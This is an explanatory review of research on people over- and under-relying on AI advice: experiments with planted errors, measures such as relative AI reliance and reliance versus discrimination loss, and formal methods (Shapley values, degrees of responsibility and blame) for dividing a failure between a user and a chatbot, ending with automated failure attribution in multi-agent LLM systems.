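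Measuring how much wrong advice lowers accuracy requires a comparison group without advice, and some experiments don't have one. Suppose very experienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent of Dratsch and colleagues' 12 images correctly by themselves. Then the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If they would have rated 82 percent correctly, the drop was about 37 points. Both of Qazi and colleagues' groups had access to a chatbot, so their trial measures the effect of errors relative to an error-free chatbot. It can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues had a group without AI, but no group with AI that was usually right.

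The researchers also decide how often the machine fails and what people believe about it. Lyell and colleagues told students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", but the software failed in half of the scenarios where it was switched on. A student who relied on it was partly relying on what the researchers had said. But the researchers had also told students always to check the drug reference, so anyone who skipped that step was ignoring a clear instruction.

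Researchers also control how easily a user can catch the error. Skitka's students could see that an instruction was wrong by looking at a gauge on the same screen. In the film quiz, someone who had never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* couldn't tell whether the car in the answer was the right one, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked it up elsewhere. Accepting a wrong answer in Skitka's experiment was a poor use of available evidence, but in the film quiz it may be little more than ignorance. We can't tell which of these happened just from the fact that someone accepted a wrong answer.

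Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. If real errors fall mostly on difficult cases, users will catch fewer of them than they do in an experiment that spreads errors evenly. If the planted errors are subtler than the model's own, users could catch more errors in practice than in the experiment. The high acceptance rates in these experiments are therefore evidence that wrong advice can mislead people, including experts, but they don't measure how often it does so in a clinic or at home.

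### A bias or a reasonable habit?

Alberdi and colleagues argue that accepting a machine's wrong answer is sometimes reasonable, although calling it a bias implies that people should have acted differently. They cite the psychologist Neville Moray, who objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator when the problem often lies in the tool. They also describe "normative reliance", in which someone who uses a good detection tool learns, correctly, that unmarked areas are probably harmless, and so sensibly spends less of their limited time searching them. The person will miss some of the targets that the tool misses, but may still miss fewer in total than without the tool.

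Whether relying on a tool pays off depends on how often it is wrong. Let G be the number of errors that correct advice prevents per 100 cases, L the number that wrong advice adds, and e the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. Using the tool then prevents this many errors per 100 cases:

(1 − e) × G − e × L

The result is zero when e = G ÷ (G + L). In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, counting omission and commission errors equally, G is about 43 and L about 86, so the alerts would reduce errors overall if they failed in fewer than one scenario in three. They failed in half, so students did worse with the software than they would have without it. If it had failed in one scenario in twenty, students with the same habits would have made about 36 fewer errors per 100 scenarios than without it. In practice their habits might change, since people tend to check a more accurate tool less.

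An AI tool can mislead experts badly when it is wrong and still do more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, discusses Dratsch and colleagues' experiment alongside MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. The trial tested a whole way of organising screening, not just radiologists' reactions to advice. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

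Whether the participants delegated sensibly depends on what they had grounds to believe. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and a person whose chatbot usually gets facts right has some grounds for believing its next answer. With 10 cents to win and 10 to lose, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. People with AI who played for money put their confidence at 74 out of 100, so by their own estimate they had good reason to answer. People without AI put theirs at 38 and had good reason to decline more often than they did. If the participants made a mistake, it was in believing the AI on such obscure details, which then led them to answer.

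The defence has limits. Payment gave participants no new information about the AI, yet they used it less and got more answers right, so some had evidently been capable of better judgement all along. Most of Skitka's students followed an instruction at least once when a gauge known to be accurate contradicted it, which is also hard to defend. And people may not realise when a machine has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The ranking improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, so students could not tell from feeling influenced whether the influence was good.

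People don't generally defer to advice, either. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people gave their own judgement too much weight even after learning how good they and their adviser were. They missed out on the most benefit when the adviser was best. The radiologists who used CheXpert also gave its predictions too little weight. People may hold on to an opinion they already have, which could explain the difference from Marcoccia and colleagues' study, where most participants had little idea about the films to begin with.

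A fairer test of a user's conduct is whether checking was worth the trouble. Checking pays when

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss from acting on it and c the cost of the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta's chatbot is wrong about sore calves once in fifty times, and that a pharmacist half an hour away would catch four in five of its mistakes. Checking is worthwhile if a missed clot would be worse for her than losing about 31 hours, which it obviously would. For a question in a pub quiz it wouldn't be. By this standard, trusting a source that is right 98 percent of the time can be perfectly reasonable in one conversation and careless in the next. But Marta can only apply it if she knows roughly how often the chatbot is wrong and how serious her symptoms might be.

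Even reasonable reliance on a tool can leave some people worse off. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a tool may lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, if those are the cases it tends to miss. A radiologist who trusts such a tool may be following the best available policy and still miss a woman's cancer that the radiologist would have found without it.

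## How can over-reliance be told apart from an inability to spot errors?

A radiologist who misses a cancer because her AI missed it may trust the AI too much in general, or she may trust it about as much as she should but be unable to tell which of its readings are wrong. Experiments with planted errors measure how often people accept wrong advice, and her miss would count in either case. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw the advice, and how well anyone could have used it.

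### First answer, advice, final answer

The usual method comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. People answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. The researchers calculate two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
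- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right first answer despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 100 percent, and higher is better. Neither uses cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

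An older method counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the older method, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' method, and two used a third. The review found little agreement on which measures to use.

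Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it. The table shows 1 − RSR, the share of cases in which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

| | Followed right advice (RAIR) | Followed wrong advice (100% − RSR) |
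|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the first group's RSR of 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the group followed right advice about as rarely as wrong advice, so they were mostly sticking to their first answers. Somebody who ignored the AI completely would have an RSR of 100 percent.

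The two measures therefore have to be read together. Riedl and Weidmann note that RAIR and RSR add up to 100 percent for anyone who follows or rejects advice regardless of whether it is right. The total was 101 percent for the first group and 108 percent for the second, so the highlighted words may have helped people choose when to follow the advice. After people saw the advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the second group and fell by 1.6 in the first.

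Explanations don't always have this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's scores by 2 to 4 points, but people also followed the AI more, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found no benefit from explanations in an experiment with 274 people. Explanations that included similar examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong answers.

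### Too little trust or too much?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify a contradiction in the older way of measuring reliance. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, since they could have matched it by accepting all its advice. Yet researchers often find that most of the errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

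An invented example shows the same contradiction. Nadia marks 100 claims as true or false with an AI's advice. She would get 60 right alone, and the AI would get 76. They agree on 60 claims and are both right about 48 of them. Of the 40 claims they disagree on, 30 are about national statistics, and the AI is right about 27 of them. The other 10 are about Nadia's home town, and the AI is right about only one. Nadia follows the AI in 20 of the 40 disagreements and gets 72 of the 100 claims right.

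| Nadia's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Claims | Older method | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 48 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
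| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |

Nadia's score of 72 is below the AI's 76, so she seems to trust it too little. But the older method counts 16 of her 28 errors as over-reliance and only 12 as under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' method removes much of this contradiction by excluding 12 of the 16 over-reliance errors, which Nadia would have made without any AI. That leaves 12 errors from rejecting right advice and 4 from accepting wrong advice.

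Guo and colleagues raise another objection, which also applies to the newer measures. Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right confuses knowing how often the AI is right in general with judging whether to follow it in a particular case. It also treats mistakes on close calls as seriously as mistakes on obvious ones. Suppose Nadia and the AI disagree about a claim, and each is equally likely to be right. If she sides with the AI and it is wrong, she was unlucky, but she doesn't need to change how she decides.

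### Splitting the loss

Guo and colleagues compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the question, the AI's answer and the person's own first answer. The decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in similar cases and picks the likelier one. The method also requires the person's solo score H, the AI's solo score M and the joint score J.

In the formulas below, p_H is the probability that the person's answer is right in a particular case, given everything the decision-maker can see, and p_M is the same probability for the AI's answer. E means the average over all cases.

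- Reliance level: γ = disagreements in which the person chose the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements
- Rational baseline: R₀ = max(E[p_H], E[p_M]) = max(H, M)
- Rational benchmark: R = E[max(p_H, p_M)]
- Value of combining the two: Δ = R − R₀
- Best score at a given reliance level: R(γ), the rational decision-maker's score if they must follow the AI in exactly a share γ of the disagreements
- Reliance loss = (R − R(γ)) ÷ Δ
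- Discrimination loss = (R(γ) − J) ÷ Δ

The baseline is the score from always following whichever partner, the human or the AI, is better overall. The benchmark is the score from choosing the better partner separately for each case. A joint score above the baseline is synergy. Someone who has to pick one of the two answers cannot expect to beat the benchmark.

For Nadia, the baseline is the AI's score of 76. The rational decision-maker sides with the AI on the 30 claims about statistics and gets 27 right, then sides with Nadia on the 10 claims about her town and gets 9 right. Adding the 48 claims that both had right gives a benchmark of 84, so the value of combining the two is 8 points. The decision-maker follows the AI in 30 of 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 75 percent. Nadia's level was 50 percent, so she under-relied on the AI.

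With 20 acceptances, Nadia would get the best score by accepting the AI's answer on the disagreements where its advantage over her is largest. All 20 are claims about statistics, and the AI should be right on 18 of them. She keeps her own answers on the other 10 statistics claims (1 right) and the 10 claims about her town (9 right), so the total is 48 + 18 + 1 + 9 = 76.

Nadia therefore lost 84 − 76 = 8 points by following the AI too rarely, and 76 − 72 = 4 points by following it on the wrong claims. Dividing each by Δ gives a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0.5. They add up to more than 1 because she finished below the baseline.

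Now suppose Omar has the same first answers and the same AI. He follows it in 75 percent of the disagreements, exactly the appropriate level, but decides when to follow it without considering the subject. On average he gets 21 right by following the AI and 3 by keeping his own answer, which also brings his total to 72.

| | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 50% | 75% |
| Best score at that level | 76 | 84 |
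| Actual score | 72 | 72 |
| Lost through reliance level | 8 points | 0 points |
| Lost through poor discrimination | 4 points | 12 points |

Telling Nadia how accurate the AI is might persuade her to use it more, but it would do little for Omar, who needs to know that the AI is bad at local news. Schemmer and colleagues' measures, RAIR and RSR, can also distinguish the two users (57 and 67 percent for Nadia, 75 and 25 percent for Omar), but they don't show how many points were lost to each problem.

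They also set a standard that nobody could meet. The rational decision-maker accepts three wrong answers about statistics because the AI gets nine in ten statistics questions right and nothing distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. Their RSR is therefore only 75 percent, even though they made the best available choice every time. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score is unattainable when errors have no pattern.

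### What went wrong in Bansal's experiment?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) first measured how accurate people were unaided, then chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate, so that people had a fair chance of beating it. In earlier experiments on AI explanations, the AI had usually been far more accurate than the person, and the pair would have done better by letting the AI decide alone.

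Researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for beer reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, some saw explanations of the AI's two most likely answers, and others saw the second explanation only when the AI was unsure.

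In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people working with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in every condition. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not raise accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose on questions the AI got right and fell on those it got wrong. The researchers suspected that over-reliance had cancelled out the explanations' benefit.

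Guo and colleagues applied their method to the LSAT questions and reached a different conclusion. People followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but the best possible score at their level of reliance was very close to the benchmark, so the extra reliance lowered their scores only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

Over-reliance can lower the score very little because of how the best score is calculated. A rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI slightly too often will do so in cases where the AI is almost as likely to be right as the person, so little is lost. People who simply became more sceptical of the AI would probably also have gained little, since they would have rejected right answers along with wrong ones.

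Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed all three tasks and compared people with an even higher standard, which they call oracle selection. This standard uses the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise the answer of a person working alone.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
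| Oracle selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |

The last row is the gain over the better partner divided by the gain the oracle would have made. On the LSAT, people with the AI scored 4.3 points more than the AI alone, out of a possible gain of 20.5 points.

Even the 4.3-point advantage is uncertain, because there were only 20 LSAT questions and the AI was wrong about seven. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how people would do on other questions of the same kind and put the advantage at 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The advantages on the two review tasks held up.

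Neither reanalysis shows that people wasted most of the AI's value through carelessness, because both use benchmarks that are too high. The oracle knows which answers are right, which no user does. In Nadia's example it would score 88, four points above the best a rational person could expect. Guo and colleagues' main estimate has a similar flaw. Their imaginary decision-maker learns from the results of the experiment, and with 20 questions that each have one right answer, this comes close to having the answer key. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together, which lowers the benchmark, but part of the discrimination loss on the LSAT is probably due to the difficulty of the questions.

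### Where people did rely too little

Sometimes the main problem is under-reliance rather than poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. People followed the AI so rarely that, at that rate, even choosing perfectly when to follow it would have left them below the AI's score alone. But the benchmark was barely above that score, because people's judgments could add almost nothing to the AI's, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment a poor test of synergy.

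In that experiment, people who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw its explanation as a heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is puzzling because a single accuracy figure doesn't identify which reviews the AI got wrong, so one would expect it to affect mainly how often people follow the advice. Guo and colleagues suggest that it helped people compare the AI with themselves. They also concede that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

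Many experiments show both problems at once. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. But the AI was right in about three-fifths of the disagreements, and people sided with it in fewer than a third.

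Berger and colleagues compared showing people the AI's advice with having a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. Using a second person was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. They attribute this both to people's poor ability to tell right advice from wrong and to their using too little advice. Their figures suggest that using too little advice explains more of the difference. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. That 18-point gap is only slightly wider than the 14-point gap among people who saw the advice.

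### The need for a first answer

Calculating a reliance level requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. Without those first answers, researchers can even confuse under-reliance with over-reliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) study settings where people see the advice from the start, and suggest as a rough rule that people over-rely if they agree with the AI more often than it is right. Nadia's final answers match the AI's on 80 claims, and the AI is right on 76, so by this rule she over-relies. The rational decision-maker matches it on 90 and seems to over-rely even more. The rule fails here because it can't separate the claims on which Nadia followed the AI from the 60 on which she already agreed with it.

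Bansal and colleagues assigned some people to work alone and showed others the AI's answer before they gave their own, so this study also lacks first answers from the second group. Any estimate of how often people in that group overruled their own judgment therefore has to rely on other people's unaided answers.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked for a first answer may become attached to it, and that many real decisions have no such step. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that this step matters when they reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the case and the AI's prediction together. A hospital whose doctors see the AI's answer immediately could therefore have a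 different mix of problems from the one researchers measure when they ask for a first answer.

People's first answers may also stop being independent of the AI over time. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence people's estimates even before they saw its advice on a new patient. If people have learned to answer as the AI does, their first answers will agree with it more often, and the usual measures will leave those cases out.

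The cases also have to be typical. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the comparison with a rational decision-maker requires the person and the AI to decide independently on a representative set of cases. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was normally 86 percent accurate, but they selected reviews on which it was right only half the time. A participant who followed it as often as its normal accuracy justified would have seemed far too trusting.

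Discrimination loss also has several possible causes. Guo and colleagues point out that a person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) instead divides the loss into the part caused by trusting the AI too little and the part caused by treating its answer as independent of one's own when both rest on the same evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made the second mistake with chest X-rays.

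### When the advice depends on the question

All these experiments used advice that was fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues' method also assumes that the person's final answer is either their own first answer or the AI's. In a conversation, a person and a chatbot can arrive at an answer that neither had at the start, so the pair could in principle beat the benchmark.

Riedl and Weidmann did a similar analysis of conversations from ChatBench, where some participants answered each question alone before discussing it with a chatbot. In 1,395 cases, either the participant's first answer or the model's answer when tested alone was right, but not both. The share of right first answers that people kept and the share of right AI answers they adopted added up to 147 percent. A total above 100 percent suggests some ability to tell good answers from bad, and this one is well above the 114 percent in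 Berger and colleagues' data.

The comparison is unreliable, though, because Berger and colleagues used the advice people saw, whereas Riedl and Weidmann used the model's performance on a solo test. They call this a proxy because it doesn't capture the model's responses to the person.

Using the model's solo answer as a proxy for the advice a user received can make a problem with the exchange look like the user's fault. Suppose Marta follows her chatbot's advice about a strained muscle, but it would have recognised a possible clot if given the full facts. A researcher who used the chatbot's solo answer would count this as under-reliance, although Marta followed the only advice she got.

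## Can a single failure be divided between user and model?

Reliance loss and discrimination loss describe how someone handled a whole set of cases. A company reviewing Marta's conversation wants to know how much of a single failure was her doing and how much was the model's.

The counterfactual test checks whether a better prompt or a better model would have made the answer right. It works well when only one of the two changes would have fixed the answer.

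The test works badly when correcting either of two errors would have prevented the failure. Marta's omission and the model's failure to ask both pass the test for this reason. If each is assigned the whole failure, the shares add up to 200 percent.

Now suppose the chatbot tells everyone with a sore calf to rest, whatever else they mention, and that a better model would account for swelling if told about it but would never ask. Marta would still get bad advice if only her prompt were better, or if only the model were, since her original prompt doesn't mention the swelling. Only both changes together would have helped, so neither the prompt nor the model passes the test, although both were clearly flawed.

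### Splitting a 50-point gain

The same difficulty appears when researchers divide an average. Suppose a company runs the same 100 questions in four ways, with these invented results:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt | 40% | 60% |
| Good prompt | 45% | 90% |

Improving both the model and the prompt raises accuracy by 50 points. If the company changes the model first, that change adds 20 points and the new prompt then adds 30. If it changes the prompt first, that change adds 5 points and the new model then adds 45. The model's share is therefore 20 or 45 points, depending only on the order of the changes. Jahani and colleagues' split of the gain in image quality had the same weakness.

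The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

- Model: (20 + 45) ÷ 2 = 32.5 points
- Prompt: (30 + 5) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points

The Shapley value averages each side's contribution over both orders of improvement, so the shares add up to 50 points and nobody can enlarge their opponent's share by picking a convenient order. Improving the model alone adds 20 points and improving the prompt alone adds 5. The other 25 appear only when both improve, so no further experiment could show that the Shapley value is correct to give half of them to each side.

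The number of parties is also a matter of convention. Suppose replacing the weak model with the strong one involves two changes, one by the provider and one by the deployer, and neither has any effect without the other. The four results stay the same, but three parties now share the 25 points, and the prompt's share falls from 17.5 to 13.3. The company must also decide what counts as a good prompt. One written by a doctor would probably make the user's contribution look larger than one written by a careful layperson would.

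Even an agreed split of the average wouldn't apply to a particular failure. With the poor prompt and the weak model, 60 of the 100 questions fail. A good prompt alone raises the number of right answers from 40 to 45. It could do this by fixing five failures and causing no new ones, or by fixing 45 failures and turning all 40 earlier successes into failures. The chance that a better prompt would have fixed a given failure is therefore between 8 and 75 percent.

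The company can do better by rerunning the failed question itself in all four ways. Chatbots often answer the same prompt differently, so it would need to run each combination several times. That would show how likely a right answer was under each one, but not what would have happened in the original conversation.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Computer scientists have tried to improve on the simple test with formal definitions. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with an election example. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, so by the simple test nobody caused the victory.

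They solve this by counting how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each supporter's responsibility is 1.

The definition gives Marta's prompt and the model a responsibility of 1 each if changing either one would have prevented the failure. If both had to change, each gets 1/2, because changing one helps only after the other has changed. The definition therefore identifies causes in the case where the simple test identified none. But the degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the failure.

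Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen form a firing squad. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. After they all fire, the one with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought the bullet equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

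This definition leaves out what it would have cost to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add it. They compare what a person did with an alternative:

Blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was with the action the person took than with the alternative. The extra cost is how much more time, effort or danger the alternative would have involved, and it is zero if the alternative involved no more. N is a number larger than any possible cost, and the larger it is, the less the alternative's inconvenience counts as an excuse. If there were several alternatives, the highest figure counts.

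Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta thought a full description of her symptoms would make bad advice only 2 percentage points less likely. Typing it would have had an extra cost of 1, and N is 10. Her blameworthiness is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. A nurse would have known that the swelling mattered and might have estimated the reduction at 60 points, which gives a blameworthiness of 0.54. If N were 2, the nurse's blameworthiness would be 0.30.

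The formula works with either set of beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warning. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. That seems right for a doctor, but the formula can't determine whether a traveller with a sore leg should also have known better. Somebody has to decide that before applying the formula, and the decision changes Marta's result by a factor of 30.

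### Blame that belongs to a group

Judging people one at a time can miss the blame they share as a group. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who will wipe out the fish in a lake if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects ten others to overfish, so each thinks his own restraint would make no difference. The formula for individual blame therefore assigns little to each fisherman, even though the group is clearly to blame.

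If Marta, a user, expects the chatbot to ignore details and the provider expects users to leave them out, each can reasonably think that a change on their own side would achieve nothing.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blame of the whole group, which depends on how much the members could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how hard coordinating would have been. If the fishermen have no common language, the group's blame is low. Marta and the provider might have needed only a line above the text box asking users to mention swelling and recent travel, and a model that responds to such details. In that case, their joint blame would be high.

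Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions for dividing a group's blame among its members. The shares must add up to the group's blame. Renaming the members must not change their shares. If a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, that member's share must be at least as large in the first situation. An earlier mathematical result shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

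The table compares the methods for Marta's two cases, leaving out costs and uncertainty.

| | Either change was enough | Only both together were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley share of the group's blame | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley shares add up properly, but they are the same in both columns. A provider that could have prevented the failure on its own gets the same share as one that could have prevented it only with the user's help. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs more information than the final shares.

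The results also depend heavily on the inputs. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everybody agrees should pass. Two members who voted no have the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 and the other only 500. Their degrees of blame are 0.073 and 0.120, respectively. A third member resembles the first but thinks that lobbying colleagues is less effective. Given her beliefs, the group's degree of blame falls from 0.390 to 0.317, but her own rises slightly to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when persuasion is weak.

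Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs and costs to use. Their definition also allows each party only one action, whereas a user and a chatbot take turns and respond to each other.

Some philosophers reject the idea that all blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew. Its flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so nobody can say what percentage of it is due to the carrots. On this view, it is a mistake to require individual shares to add up to the whole. The 25 points in the accuracy example, which appear only when the prompt and the model both improve, are plausibly indivisible in the same way.

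### Judging the AI by what it should have done

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to the Shapley value for a different reason. It can assign more of the blame to a party that contributes more to a task, which may not match people's sense of who is responsible. They also want to judge an AI by what it should have known, even when that differs from what would have changed the outcome.

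Their rules apply to a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They classify an error by asking whether a person working without the AI would also have made it.

| Would a person alone have made the error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
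| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |

The middle row departs from the counterfactual test. Flagging the case would not have changed the outcome, because the person would also have got it wrong. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI responsible, arguing that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a person might help.

They illustrate the framework with two case studies. For essay grading, they used persuasive essays by American eighth-graders that two people had each scored from 1 to 6, and replaced one grader with GPT-4. They then measured how well the new totals agreed with the official scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.478, and they report 1 − 0.478 = 0.522 as the system's overall degree of blameworthiness.

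The 0.522 figure measures how far the totals differed from the official ones across all the essays. It doesn't separate GPT-4's share of the disagreement from the remaining human grader's, and it isn't specific to any one essay. It is also calculated as if the official human scores were flawless. Two human graders can disagree too, so some of the difference might have been there without GPT-4.

The other study does assign individual errors. The task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger classifier standing in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors, the "doctor" alone would have avoided 73 and made the other 85. The AI had flagged only two of those 85. Under the rules, the AI and the designers of the flagging are responsible for 156 errors and the "doctor" for two.

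More than half of those 156 rest on the assumed duty to ask. For 83 of them, asking would not have helped, so by the ordinary counterfactual test the failure to ask wasn't a cause. The framework justifies this duty only by appealing to responsible AI, and an AI that always asked would save no time. A hospital that held doctors to an equally demanding standard, such as spot-checking the cases the AI decides alone, would divide the same 158 errors very differently.

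The standard for people is also odd. The doctor is responsible for the two flagged errors even though, by definition, they were beyond the doctor's ability. But if a doctor who would have been right alone defers to the AI's wrong suggestion on a flagged case, the error counts as avoidable and the doctor bears no responsibility for it. The rules therefore never count automation bias as the doctor's error. They also don't fit chatbot conversations very well, because the person starts the exchange and decides what the AI sees.

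### Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's work

Developers of multi-agent AI systems have a similar problem. In these systems, several LLMs divide up a task. For example, one might plan while another searches the web and a third writes code. If the final answer is wrong, developers have to find out where the error occurred. In automated failure attribution, another LLM reads the record of the run and names the agent and step responsible.

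A responsible step is usually defined counterfactually. In *DeFA* (2026), an LLM judges whether correcting a given step would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps meet this test, the LLM selects one by comparing how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence is.

Automated failure attribution still has low accuracy. Who&When, a widely used benchmark from 2025, contains failed runs in which experts marked the decisive error. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 percent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short records, which averaged nine steps, and found the decisive step 52.4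 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long records, which averaged 29 steps, and found it 39.3 percent of the time.

Naming the right agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 82.1 percent of the long records. Judging from the percentages, there were only 28 long records, so small differences between models mean little.

Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of seven small open models. A simple classifier trained on a model's activity usually located the faulty step much better than the model's own reply did. One model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in 12.7 percent of the short records, while the classifier found it in 47.6 percent. Some of the low accuracy may therefore come from how models turn the information in their internal activity into an answer. The researchers could not test this on the strongest models, whose internals aren't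 public.

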